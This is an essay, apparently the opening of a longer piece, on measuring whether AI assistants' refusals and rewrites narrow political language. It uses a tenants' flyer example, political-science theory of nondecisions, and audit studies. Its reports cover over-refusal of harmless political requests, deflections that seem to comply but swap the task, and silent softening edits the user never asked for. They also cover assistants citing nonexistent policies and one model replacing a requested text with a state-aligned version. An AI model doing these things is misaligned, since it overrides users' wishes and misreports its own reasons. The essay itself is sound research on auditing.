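# Measuring Whether AI Assistants' Refusals and Rewrites Narrow Political Vocabulary

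## How can an assistant narrow political language without the user noticing?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out writing tasks in ordinary conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. A company then trains the model further to respond to requests. People use assistants for job applications and school essays, but also for political work, such as writing a petition or a speech for a council meeting, or summarizing what each party proposes on housing.

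Assistants sometimes decline requests, leave things out of answers, or tone down text they are editing without being asked to. Each of these choices may be sensible on its own, but over millions of texts they could cause narrowing, a reduction in the range of topics people raise, positions they take or words they use. Narrowing differs from directional bias, which is an average shift of texts towards one side of an issue. For example, an assistant that turned every angry leaflet, left or right, into the same mild paragraph would narrow political language without favouring either side.

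Even a slight tendency to avoid certain political words matters because so many people use language models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at more than a billion each week and lists writing, editing and generating ideas as the most common use. The paper does not separately count people who write with an assistant, and political writing can only be a fraction of the total, but it cites speeches in the UK Parliament among the texts that models have helped to produce. A model's tendency to avoid a word affects every text that passes through it, many more than one human editor could handle.

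### Where companies shape political behaviour

A refusal can come from either the model or the product built on it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, defines the assistant as the entity that a user or developer interacts with. (The edition of 29 October 2026 uses the name "GPT" instead, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).) The underlying model may serve many products at once. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, gives the examples of a company's own chatbot, a bank's customer service tool and an independent developer's writing app in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*. The Board points out that a product's maker can add its own policies but may find it much harder to override a restriction inside the model.

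Narrowing can start with the training data. Companies select and filter the text a model learns from, and the model picks up associations that nobody chose. If most pages that mention rent strikes describe them as a legal problem, the model could treat them that way too, even when a tenant wants to organise one.

Next, the company has the model produce several answers to the same request, and people or another model rate them. Further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that were rated highly. If the raters prefer calm and balanced replies to political questions, the model may learn to write that way in general, even when a user asks for a protest flyer and wants it to be neither.

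Written rules guide much of this training. In the October 2025 edition of its rules, OpenAI tells its models that no topic is off limits, reasoning that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is "itself a form of agenda". It also says that selectively omitting viewpoints can be a form of steering. The same edition forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular group. It allows a persuasive speech for a candidate addressed to everyone, but not posts that stir up anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25 by playing on their economic anxieties. Plenty of ordinary campaigning falls between those two examples. A flyer that warns tenants about losing their homes addresses one group and touches its economic fears, so a cautious reading of the rule could forbid it even if nothing in it is manipulative.

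The October 2026 edition keeps most of this structure. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with an earlier version and found the order of authority among instructions fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should still approach questions objectively by default, and a user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. OpenAI acknowledges in both the October 2025 and October 2026 editions that its models do not yet fully follow the rules, so the rulebook is weak evidence of what an assistant will do with a given flyer, though it is a good guide to what the company wants.

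A company that builds a product on a model usually places a message before the conversation, telling the model how to behave. OpenAI ranks these messages above anything the user writes and notes that users may not know they exist. In one of its examples, a developer instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user who asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action gets a firm no, with no sign that the developer chose the answer. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude here, but where users expect objectivity, especially in ChatGPT itself, it prohibits third-party customisation whose biases or omissions could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

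In another of OpenAI's examples, a hidden message marked strictly confidential tells the assistant, "Never use the word 'delve' in your responses". If the user asks whether the instructions contain that word, the assistant should decline to answer. OpenAI picked a harmless word to illustrate a rule about secrecy, but a product's maker could write the same kind of instruction about "rent strike" or "death tax".

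The last layer is filters, which are separate programs that check a request or a response and can block it, whatever the model would have done. Google and Microsoft, which sell access to models through their cloud services, both offer such filters, and customers can switch them off.

A user sees only the combined result of all these layers. The Oversight Board warns that the reasons a model gives do not reliably explain its behaviour, so asking the assistant for its reasons does not help much. It may confidently cite a policy that does not exist. An outside auditor can therefore establish what an assistant does to political text long before anyone can establish why.

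### One flyer, four responses

In a constructed example, a tenants' group asks an assistant for help with a flyer that reads, "The mayor is stealing our homes. Stop paying rent on 1 May." A homeowners' group in the same city, angry about rising property taxes, asks for help with a flyer that reads, "The mayor is stealing our homes. Stop paying property tax on 1 May." Both flyers make the same accusation and call for withholding money on the same date, but rent strikes belong mostly to the political left and tax revolts mostly to the right.

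| Response | What the tenants receive | What the homeowners receive |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with material that accuses an official of a crime." | The same sentence |
| Deflection | An overview of housing policy, with the arguments of tenants and of landlords | An overview of property tax, with the arguments of taxpayers and of the council |
| Omission | A finished flyer about the mayor and the homes, with no rent strike | A finished flyer about the mayor and the homes, with no tax strike |
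| Softening edit | "Residents have concerns about housing policy and are reviewing their rent payments from 1 May." | "Homeowners have concerns about local taxation and are reviewing their tax payments from 1 May." |

The two requests differ legally as well as politically. Withholding a tax breaks the law, while withholding rent usually breaches a lease and is legal in some places when a landlord neglects repairs. An assistant that helped the tenants but refused the homeowners might be reacting to that legal difference rather than to the politics. Pairs of political requests nearly always differ in some way besides their politics.

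A refusal is a response that declines the task, with or without giving a reason. It is the most visible of the four. Both groups know they have no flyer, and they can rephrase the request, try another assistant or write it themselves. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. Whether the two flyers are harmless is debatable, since each urges people to withhold money they may owe.

A deflection appears to comply but replaces the task with another, as when the tenants asked for a flyer and got an essay. Anyone who compares the response with the request will notice, but the essay is polite, informative and on the right subject, so a person who has never made a flyer may think it is the best the tool can do. The Oversight Board classes such responses as refusals. Its researchers counted a task as refused when they asked for a yes or a no and got both sides in roughly equal measure.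 That is reasonable if the aim is to count tasks left undone, but studying what users notice requires separate terms for deflections and refusals.

An omission is relevant content missing from an answer that was not refused; some researchers call it soft censorship or soft moderation. How visible it is depends on what the user already knows. The tenants wrote the line about rent themselves, so they will probably notice when the assistant removes it. But if a tenant who has never heard of a rent strike asks what people can do about rising rents, and the answer covers only letters to the council, legal aid and mediation, that tenant has nothing to compare it with. OpenAI's 2025 rulebook gives a starker example, in which a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. One of the answers it marks as unacceptable describes the founding of the People's Republic, the parades and Mao's mausoleum,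 but never mentions the protests and killings of 1989. Every sentence is about the square, so a reader new to the history would have no reason to suspect a gap. Political scientists use the term "nondecision" for a related process, which keeps a grievance from ever becoming an issue to be decided.

A softening edit is a change made while rewriting that weakens a claim, an accusation or a demand in the user's text. In the table, the assistant has replaced "stealing" with "concerns" and "stop paying" with "reviewing", and has removed the mayor from the sentence. The edits leave no visible gap in the flyer, because the housing, the rent and the date are all still there, in better grammar. The group also asked for changes, so the loss of "stealing" looks like one more improvement among the corrected commas and tidier line breaks. Tenants who still have their draft could find the change by comparing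 the two versions, but few people do that with a flyer. Softening edits are therefore among the least visible ways to narrow language, along with omissions of things the user never knew about.

An assistant can change this order by disclosing what it leaves out. In another of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks for a roommate ad that excludes white people. The model response is an ad without the exclusion, preceded by an explanation of what was left out and why. The user loses a demand but knows it, as with a refusal. An assistant could likewise tell the tenants, in one line above the flyer, that it had dropped the rent strike because of the risk of eviction. They could then put it back.

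### Topics and words

The four responses describe what happens to a request, but not whether the assistant is suppressing a topic or only certain words. In topic-level suppression, the assistant refuses, avoids or omits a subject whatever words people use for it. In vocabulary-level suppression, it allows the subject but removes or replaces some of the words.

Rewording a request while keeping its subject the same helps show whether the subject or the wording is the obstacle. Suppose the tenants now ask, in very mild language, for a notice inviting neighbours to consider withholding rent together. If the assistant still leaves out withholding rent, the obstacle is the subject of rent strikes. If it writes the notice as asked, the obstacle was the earlier wording, perhaps "stealing" or the bare command to stop paying. One rewording will not settle the question, because the same request can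 bring different responses on different tries.

Vocabulary-level suppression can affect more than style, because many political words carry an argument. Opponents of the tax on inherited estates call it the "death tax", which suggests that the state is taxing people for dying. If an assistant corrects this to "estate tax" in a campaigner's leaflet, the campaigner can still discuss the tax but loses that way of arguing against it. The same happens when a union writes "wage theft" and the assistant changes it to "payroll discrepancies". Words like these, whose use is part of the dispute, are contested terms. A search for forbidden topics would miss both changes because the topics themselves are still allowed.

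### Why one edit proves nothing

A good human editor might make all of these changes to the tenants' flyer. Saying that a mayor is stealing homes alleges a crime, and an editor concerned about libel would query it. An experienced organiser might cut the rent strike because half the building would face eviction, or might prefer "concerns" because the flyer has to win over neighbours who voted for the mayor. Anyone who shortens a text also loses some of its content.

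How much an assistant may change depends on the instruction. A user who asks it to "make this sound more professional" invites some softening and has little ground for complaint, but a user who asks it to "fix the spelling" does not. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the norm among copyeditors as small, targeted changes that preserve the author's voice, and the models they tested often overstepped it. OpenAI set a similar standard in 2025 for tasks such as translation or reformatting: the assistant should change nothing that the user did not ask it to change, though in a live conversation it may point out that a change seems warranted. Under the 2026 edition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the model can tell a user that they might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. By that standard, an assistant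 may warn the tenants that "stealing" could bring a lawyer's letter, but it should not replace the word without telling them.

A single breach of the standard, even a clear one, could be chance. A model's word choice is partly random, so if a user submits the same flyer ten times, seven of the rewrites may keep "stealing" and three may drop it. A screenshot of one of those three would look damning but would be weak evidence about the assistant.

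Evidence of narrowing has to come from many texts. An auditor can have the assistant rewrite several hundred flyers on different causes, all under the same instruction, and count how often the accusations and demands remain. Giving the same flyers to human editors shows how much of the loss is ordinary editing, and comparing the tenants' flyers with the homeowners' shows whether one side loses more. Quite possibly both lose equally, and several hundred different complaints are all rewritten as "concerns".

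## When does leaving something out count as suppression?

Every flyer, summary or answer leaves out nearly everything its writer could have included. To call an omission suppression, an auditor needs a way to tell it from ordinary selection. Political scientists faced the same problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when they argued about whether powerful people in American cities could keep a grievance out of politics altogether, and how a researcher would know. They wrote about mayors, steel companies and school boards, so applying their ideas to AI assistants is an inference, except where a recent source makes the connection.

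### Decisions, and what never reaches them

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, argued in 1957 that one person, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. Four years later he published *Who Governs?*, a study of New Haven, Connecticut. As Lukes (2021) describes in *Power*, a book whose central essay dates from 1974, Dahl examined a series of decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. For each decision he recorded who had proposed the winning plan, who had vetoed someone else's plan and whose plan had failed, then added up each person's successes and defeats. Different people were most successful in each field, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city, a position scholars call pluralism.

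A tally of this kind misses proposals that nobody dared to make. Bachrach and Baratz (1962) raised this objection in *Two Faces of Power*. One of their examples was a citizens' commission that worked with New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, on redevelopment. The commission neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's, which Dahl took as a sign of weakness. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it could equally have been a sign of strength, if Lee never proposed anything the commission would dislike. Dahl himself had noted how well Lee judged what it would accept. Under what political scientists call the rule of anticipated reactions, people limit what they ask for to what they expect others to allow.

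Dahl was probably right about this case. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, drew on direct observation of Lee and his lieutenants. He pointed out that Dahl had much other evidence, and that New Haven's residents had come to see the commission as controlled by the mayor. But Dahl needed that other evidence to settle the matter, because the commission's silence was consistent with both explanations.

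Anticipated reactions could shape an assistant too. According to The New Republic, Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, sent four AI companies letters with formal demands after their chatbots ranked Donald Trump worst of the recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers could be a form of consumer fraud. A company that wanted to prevent such letters could train its models to avoid the subject without any official ordering it to. The letters are not evidence that any company did so.

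In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) called the second face of power "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They took the phrase "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued that any organisation favours some conflicts over others, so that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a town that settles everything by unanimous vote will hear few unpopular proposals, whatever its reasons for adopting the custom.

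### How to observe a non-event

Bachrach and Baratz accepted that nobody can observe a nondecision, but argued that "a latent issue is discernible and so is the mobilization of bias". A latent issue is a grievance that people already hold but have not managed to turn into a public question. A researcher can document the grievance and the values and procedures that work against it, then study how those values and procedures affect it.

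Their example came from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious complaints but kept quiet, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it decided everything unanimously and that few of its leaders were professionals. No board ever voted the complaints down, but an interviewer could still learn what they were and observe the customs that discouraged the administrators from raising them. Wolfinger noticed that in the same study the village board gave way to organised residents to avoid facing rival candidates, which shows that anticipated reactions can restrain officials as well as their critics.

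*Power and Poverty* (1970), as Lukes describes it, turned the idea into a rule. The observer must find out whether the people who seem to lose under existing arrangements have grievances, either open ones or covert ones that have not yet entered politics. If there are none, the observer must presume that people agree with those arrangements.

Both the grievance and the bias have counterparts with AI assistants. The grievances are in the drafts that people submit, and in the leaflets, speeches and posts they write without help. The bias is the assistant's tendency to drop certain content, which an auditor can observe by giving it many drafts.

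### What a quiet edit resembles

Bachrach and Baratz also distinguished several ways A can get B to comply. Power, in their strict sense, requires a threat. Suppose a sentry points a gun at a stranger and orders him to halt. If the stranger stops out of fear, the sentry has exercised power. If the stranger is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he would have stopped without the threat, and the sentry has authority instead. If the stranger is deaf, the sentry has no power over him at that moment, because he does not know what the sentry wants.

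| Relationship | Why B complies | A constructed case with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Power | B fears losing something B values more | A campaigner deletes an accusation for fear that the company will close the account |
| Influence | B changes course without a threat and without finding the demand reasonable | A campaigner copies the assistant's milder style because it sounds more educated |
| Authority | B finds the demand reasonable by B's own values | A campaigner reads a warning about libel, agrees with it and changes the word |
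| Manipulation | B does not recognise the source or the exact nature of the demand | A campaigner prints the flyer without noticing that "stealing" has gone |

A quiet edit is closest to manipulation, since the user goes along with it without knowing it happened. But in the 1963 account a manipulator "seeks to disguise" what he wants, and a model that has merely picked up a mild style in training isn't disguising anything. The account's text also describes manipulation as involving a conflict of values, while its table of examples describes it as involving none. The flyer does involve some kind of conflict, because the tenants chose "stealing" and the finished text lacks it, but it is hard to say with whom. So "manipulation" describes the user's position fairly well but may be quite unfair to the company.

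Disclosure moves the case closer to authority. Bachrach and Baratz, borrowing from Carl Friedrich, hold that a communication has authority when its source could back it with reasons that make sense by the listener's own values. The source need not give the reasons, but they have to exist. If an assistant notes above the flyer that it replaced "stealing" because of the risk of a libel suit, and the risk is real, the tenants are dealing with authority. If the listener wrongly believes that good reasons exist, the authority is "false". An assistant that cites a nonexistent company policy has false authority until the user checks.

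### Shaping what people want

The tenants at least know they want a rent strike. Lukes argued that power can work earlier, by shaping what people want. He called Dahl's view of power one-dimensional, Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional and his own three-dimensional. In the third dimension, people have no grievance to suppress because they see their situation as natural or cannot imagine an alternative. Lukes therefore rejected the assumption that an absence of grievances implies genuine consensus, because it rules out manipulated consensus by definition.

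In return, Lukes accepted a heavy burden of proof. Anyone who alleges this kind of power must justify believing that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and must identify the mechanism that stopped them. Open conflict provides the first justification, because if A and B want different things and A prevails, B would presumably otherwise have done what B wanted. Where there is no open conflict, Lukes suggested watching what people do when a constraint loosens or an opportunity appears. Low castes in India, for example, often adopted Brahmin customs to rise in the hierarchy, although the rules forbade it, and many Untouchables converted to religions that preached equality.

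*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies this debate to AI by modeling a person who receives advice from an AI system. It treats Dahl's kind of power as the extent to which the person follows the advice instead of doing what they would have done by default. It treats agenda control, the kind Bachrach and Baratz added, as a reduction in the outcomes the person can guarantee. The model cannot capture Lukes's third dimension because it does not represent changes in what the person wants.

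That gap is understandable, because the third dimension is very hard to measure. A tenant who has only ever read about mediation and legal aid may never want a rent strike, and no study of the assistant's answers alone can detect this effect on the tenant. Researchers could partly test for it by giving some tenants an answer that mentions rent strikes and others an answer that does not, then asking everyone what they would like to do. If the first group showed more interest in a strike, the omission would have affected what people want.

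### Gary and East Chicago

Lukes took his model of good evidence from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted against pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it acted, no strong party.

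East Chicago was thus evidence of what Gary might have done. Crenson described a company that mostly did nothing. Its reputation alone discouraged people from raising the issue. When activists raised it anyway, executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then take no position, and one activist complained that a fight might at least have accomplished something. (An assistant's deflection is similar, since a polite overview gives the user nothing to argue with.) Crenson then examined interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

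The comparison depends on an assumption about what people in Gary wanted. They would plausibly rather not breathe poison, but Lukes added the proviso that cleaner air would not cost them their jobs. Baldwin writes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that this proviso "goes to the heart of the matter". Steelworkers who valued both their health and their wages may have kept quiet by choice. In the 2005 edition of his book, Lukes accepted that people's interests are multiple and conflicting. The tenants' interests conflict too, since they want both to protest and to keep their homes. Some of them might be relieved to see the rent strike removed from the flyer.

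Researchers have already compared AI systems in the way that Gary was compared with another city. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT refused only 7 per cent of the time on abortion, while the other five systems refused between 76 and 100 per cent of the time. The subject itself therefore doesn't force a system to refuse, and the difference must come from how the other companies built their systems, deliberately or not. However, the study scored answers by the position they took, so in some of these refusals the system may have discussed abortion but declined to take a side. The comparison also doesn't show which systems have a problem. It was fairly obvious which city had the problem with air pollution, but plenty of people would prefer an assistant that keeps its views on abortion to itself.

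A comparison between systems also fails if they all behave alike. Lukes discusses a related puzzle in which two people each do enough to change B's course, so neither alone makes a difference to the result. If every major assistant replaced "stealing" with "concerns", switching assistants would not bring the word back, and comparing them would not reveal the substitution. The auditor would need human editors, or texts that people wrote alone, to serve as the comparison, as East Chicago did.

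### The critics' case

Wolfinger thought the idea of nondecisions superfluous. He argued that it rested on unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that were hard or impossible to get, and that even the obtainable data would support no sensible conclusion about who held power. He could cite Bachrach and Baratz's own fieldwork in Baltimore. They had advised researchers to begin by studying the political and social views of everyone concerned, but they reported no such study themselves and barely mentioned the results of their survey of residents. They had also warned that questioning people directly would help little, because those involved might be unaware of a nondecision or might want to conceal it, so it is unclear what data a researcher could collect.

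The definition was easier to criticize. By 1970 "nondecision" had come to mean a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger observed that, under this definition, the decision-maker makes one "every time he wins". The Baltimore examples supported his point, since a concept that covers all of them would cover almost anything a city government does. They included conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and a business association's warm support for racial integration, which supposedly weakened militant Black residents by widening their split with moderate ones.

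Another pluralist, Nelson Polsby, had asked which non-events deserve attention, given that every event has an infinity of alternatives. He would accept outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get, but not a list that an outside observer had drawn up without regard to what residents wanted. Wolfinger argued, in a passage Lukes quotes in order to answer it, that the supply of nondecisions is endless, so researchers of any ideology can find the ones they are looking for. Wolfinger also argued that if a theory of rational behaviour predicts that poor residents will protest and they do not, the researcher cannot tell whether someone stopped them or the theory was wrong.

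Lukes replied that power may have been exercised even when that is hard to show. This is logically correct, but it leaves the researcher with nothing to report. His better answer was Crenson's study, which had evidence of both what people would have wanted and what obstructed them.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, found that Bachrach and Baratz had used "nondecision" for two different things. One is covert control, in which someone quietly blocks a challenge from a particular target. The other is a general mobilization of bias, which is not necessarily aimed at anyone and may even work against the people in charge. An assistant could exhibit either. A product's maker who secretly tells it never to write "rent strike" is exercising covert control, whereas a habit of mild phrasing that the model absorbed from millions of web pages is general bias, though the resulting flyers might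 be identical.

Debnam would treat a community's inaction as a matter of power if researchers could show that it was intentional. Lukes required only that those responsible could have known about the harm. On his account, a drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its managers did not know of the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. AI companies are in the drug company's position, since they can test their own models for lost words and topics. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a written dialogue with Lukes, Clarissa Hayward objects that even this standard ties power too closely to agents who can be blamed. Housing markets in older American cities, for example, constrain the poor through many people's uncoordinated choices. She would study such constraints as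 power wherever they are significant, unequal and possible to remedy. Her approach would suit the case of a mild house style that nobody at an AI company chose.

Frey (1971), who described himself as a noncombatant, gave the most practical reply to Wolfinger in *Comment*. He proposed that researchers first establish, from theory or comparison, which attempts at influence to expect, and then look for whatever prevented them. He thought Bachrach and Baratz had hinted at this in 1963, but he criticized their 1970 book because one definition required suppression to succeed while another required only an attempt.

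In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), Bachrach and Baratz accused Debnam of contradicting himself by claiming both that the usual methods for studying decisions could observe these acts and that the acts were unobservable non-events. But they conceded, citing Crenson and Lukes, that their own idea of interests, which relied on what people expressed, might be too narrow for a place where nobody seems to dissent.

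Baldwin argues that the dispute had little to do with the concept of power. Dahl's 1957 definition was broad enough to cover agenda control, as Lukes has since admitted, and Dahl's critics mostly attacked one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*. If Baldwin is right, the dispute was about measurement, which makes it more useful to an auditor.

### A test in four parts

An auditor could count a missing topic or word as suppression when four conditions hold. This test is inferred by combining arguments from both sides of the debate, and none of the scholars involved proposed it.

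1. There is independent evidence that people want to raise the topic or use the word.
2. But for the assistant, the topic or word would have been in the text.
3. An identifiable group loses by its absence.
4. No adequate reason of safety or accuracy, and no instruction from the user, accounts for the removal.

The first condition meets Polsby's demand that the wants belong to the people under study, not the observer. But it excludes Lukes's third dimension of power. If an assistant had taught people not to want rent strikes, there would be no evidence that they wanted them, and the test would find no suppression.

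The second condition is a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened otherwise, which Lukes required and Crenson supplied. Lukes also asked for a mechanism. An auditor can provide only part of one, by showing that the assistant made the change but not which part of its training or instructions was responsible. The condition does not require intent, for the reason Lukes gave about the drug company. An auditor who finds suppression is therefore reporting an effect, without deciding who is to blame for it.

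The definition requires that some group be disadvantaged, because otherwise every edit would count as suppression. An assistant that trimmed everyone's adjectives would narrow political language without suppressing anyone. The group could be the left or the right, but it could also be tenants, speakers of a regional dialect, or people who accuse an official of wrongdoing.

People will argue most about whether a reason is adequate. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats censorship as the refusals tied to suppressing politically sensitive content, and attributes other refusals to ethics, safety or a lack of knowledge. The paper calls this distinction inherently challenging, and it covers only explicit refusals, not quiet omissions. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, is more suspicious and describes refusal as "a site of power" shaped by institutional risk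 management. If so, a company cannot meet the fourth condition just by saying "safety". But a refusal can be an exercise of power and still be justified, as when an assistant declines to help someone forge ballots.

The idea of reasoned elaboration offers a rough standard. A reason is adequate if the company could justify it to the user in terms of what the user is trying to do or, failing that, in terms of harm to someone else.

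### The tenants' flyer

Suppose the tenants asked only for a spelling check, and the assistant returned the version in which residents "have concerns" and "are reviewing" their rent payments. Their draft meets the first condition because they wrote "stealing", "stop paying" and "the mayor" before the assistant was involved. To test the second, an auditor would submit the draft to the assistant a hundred times and give it to human editors with the same instruction. If the assistant removed "stealing" in sixty of the hundred rewrites and almost no editors did, the assistant would be responsible for nearly all of the loss.

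The third condition is less straightforward. The homeowners' flyer about property tax lost the same words, so comparing left with right would show neither side at a disadvantage. The mayor benefits from both edits, though, so the losing group may be people who accuse officials. To check, the auditor could submit an equally exaggerated flyer that reads, "The mayor is saving our homes." If the assistant usually keeps "saving" but usually removes "stealing", the mayor's critics are losing strong language that the mayor's supporters keep.

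The three changes differ on the fourth condition. Accuracy is at least a reason to query "stealing", and the risk of eviction is a reason to warn the tenants, although they may know it and accept it. Removing the mayor is harder to excuse, because nothing libellous remains once "stealing" has gone, and residents may surely have concerns about their mayor. None of the three changes merely corrects spelling, and if they all recurred across many flyers, removing the mayor would be the clearest case of suppression and removing "stealing" the most debatable.

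An omission needs different evidence from a rewrite because there is no user's draft to compare with the answer. Suppose a tenant asks what people can do about rising rents and the answer never mentions rent strikes. The auditor would have to look at tenants' unions, local newspapers and past strikes to show that tenants in general discuss the option. That evidence could support a conclusion about how the assistant treats the topic, but not about what this tenant wanted to know.

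### What rerunning a request can settle

An auditor can submit the same flyer to an assistant a thousand times, then change one word and submit it a thousand times more, whereas Crenson could not rerun Gary's history without US Steel. This makes Wolfinger's complaint about unobtainable data much weaker here, at least for the second condition. His dilemma about silence is also weaker where there is a draft, because the auditor can see from it, without a theory of rational behaviour, that the tenants wanted to say "stealing".

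Rerunning a test cannot correct a biased choice of words or a loose definition of suppression. An assistant might drop any of countless words, and an auditor who dislikes landlords may test "rent strike" and never think of "tax revolt". Taking the words from what people on several sides write would help. An auditor who counts every changed word as suppression will find suppression in every rewrite.

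Measuring an assistant's behaviour also does not reveal the reasons for it. The Oversight Board compared how often models refused to write critical flyers and poems about different jurisdictions, and suggested that products built on those models could be "inadvertently propagating" restrictions that reflect the efforts of particular governments. As AEI, an American think tank, points out, the Board admits that it "cannot determine the causes" of the association it found between refusals and national laws against criticism. More runs would make the association more certain but would not show whether it came from the training data, the people who rated answers or a company's fear of a government.

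Wolfinger's doubt about drawing conclusions from such data still mostly holds. A thousand rewrites can show how an assistant changes a flyer, but they include nothing from users who have stopped asking, and they don't show whether the tenants put "stealing" back before printing it. Someone would have to study the city to learn whether the mayor faced less pressure as a result.

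## How can an auditor find the topics a model will not discuss?

A list of test topics can expose only the refusals its author thought to look for, so an auditor who doesn't think of rent strikes won't learn how an assistant treats them. The choice of topics can also greatly change the result. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) tested six models with 17 prompts about each of 400 books, half of them restricted. The models refused in 0.07 per cent of the 40,800 tests. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had the highest refusal rate for restricted books, at 10 refusals in 3,400 tests. But when other researchers asked a version of DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 to repeat articles on subjects that China censors, it refused about 31 per cent of them. The tasks differed as well as the topics, so both results can be right, but an auditor who saw only the book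 study would conclude that the model refuses almost nothing.

Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. One is to borrow a very broad list of topics from an outside body and test the model on it repeatedly. The other is to elicit the refused topics from the model itself, without a list.

### A broad list, tested repeatedly

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach with a system called AI Watchman, which covers 421 social issues in 52 categories. Of the 421 issues, 401 are research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and earlier research had found the other 20 to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. The researchers searched Wikipedia for each issue, discarded irrelevant pages and kept fixed versions of 3,121 articles, which they also translated into Chinese.

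Every two weeks, the system prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each article. DeepSeek's chatbot received the articles in both languages. Once a week, the system also submitted the articles to OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags harmful text.

| System | Refused or flagged, all articles | Refused or flagged, topics censored in China | Category with the most refusals or flags |
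|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | Politics and government |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% | 5.2% | Topics censored in China |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | Topics censored in China |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | Topics censored in China |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | US political figures |

The overall rates are low partly because Pew's list of topics is so broad, covering texting and e-reading as well as abortion and gun policy. DeepSeek and OpenAI's filter have nearly the same overall rate, but DeepSeek's refusals are far more concentrated on Chinese politics.

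Borrowing Pew's list prevents researchers from picking only topics likely to embarrass a company, but it makes their coverage depend on what an American pollster studies. The list includes "Homeownership and Renting" and "Taxes" but not rent strikes or tax revolts, so the system tests those only if one of the selected articles discusses them.

Dai and colleagues sorted the models' explanations for refusing into four types: the text was too long, it broke a content policy, it contained unverified information, or it carried a legal risk. GPT-5 declined to repeat an article on the "Weinstein effect" because its allegations about real people could be defamatory. Length was the stated reason for 69.8 per cent of GPT-4.1's refusals, even though the researchers shortened the texts and tried again. GPT-4.1 gave that reason for refusing an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but it repeated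 more than 380 longer ones, so length was at best part of the explanation.

The refusal rate fell from 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 1.2 per cent for GPT-5, but most of that fall may be because GPT-5 refuses less often to copy long texts. Only 5.2 per cent of GPT-5's refusals cited length, and without such refusals the rates are roughly 1.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 per cent for GPT-5. The researchers took the overall fall as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less.

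The system's method of counting refusals adds to the doubt. It searches responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", which the researchers collected by reading each model's first set of answers. A list that works for one model may miss many refusals by its successor, and GPT-5 required an almost entirely new set of phrases. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72 per cent of GPT-4o's unexplained refusals had identical wording, whereas newer models vary their wording and give reasons. The Oversight Board also found that refusals of political criticism took many forms.

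AI Watchman also excludes responses that fail to do the task without saying so. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it instead produced one calling the island an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 often offered a neutral summary or a version with passages removed. OpenAI's newer models increasingly deflect or omit material instead of openly refusing, so a falling refusal rate could hide a rise in these other failures.

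### What copying an encyclopedia can show

Asking models to copy a text is a useful test because every model receives the same neutrally worded request, and anyone can check whether the copy is complete. If a model refuses, the cause is unlikely to be an insult or a loaded question in the request.

Few people need an assistant to copy an encyclopedia article, and testing a model this way could mislead an auditor in either direction. GPT-5 refused to repeat an article on ethnic stereotypes but immediately summarised it, so the subject was not off limits. A single passage can also be enough to block a long article. Of the texts OpenAI's filter flagged, 81.5 per cent were flagged for violence, including biographical material about Joe Biden's family that described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. That flag is a poor guide to how the filter treats presidential politics.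 Conversely, a model might copy an article about the history of rent strikes but refuse to write a flyer for tenants organising one.

AI Watchman's refusal rates may be higher or lower than those for ordinary requests. The test is better suited to detecting changes over time, because the articles and the instruction stay the same. If a model repeats an article in July but refuses to in September, a change in the article can't explain the refusal.

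### How little a clean result proves

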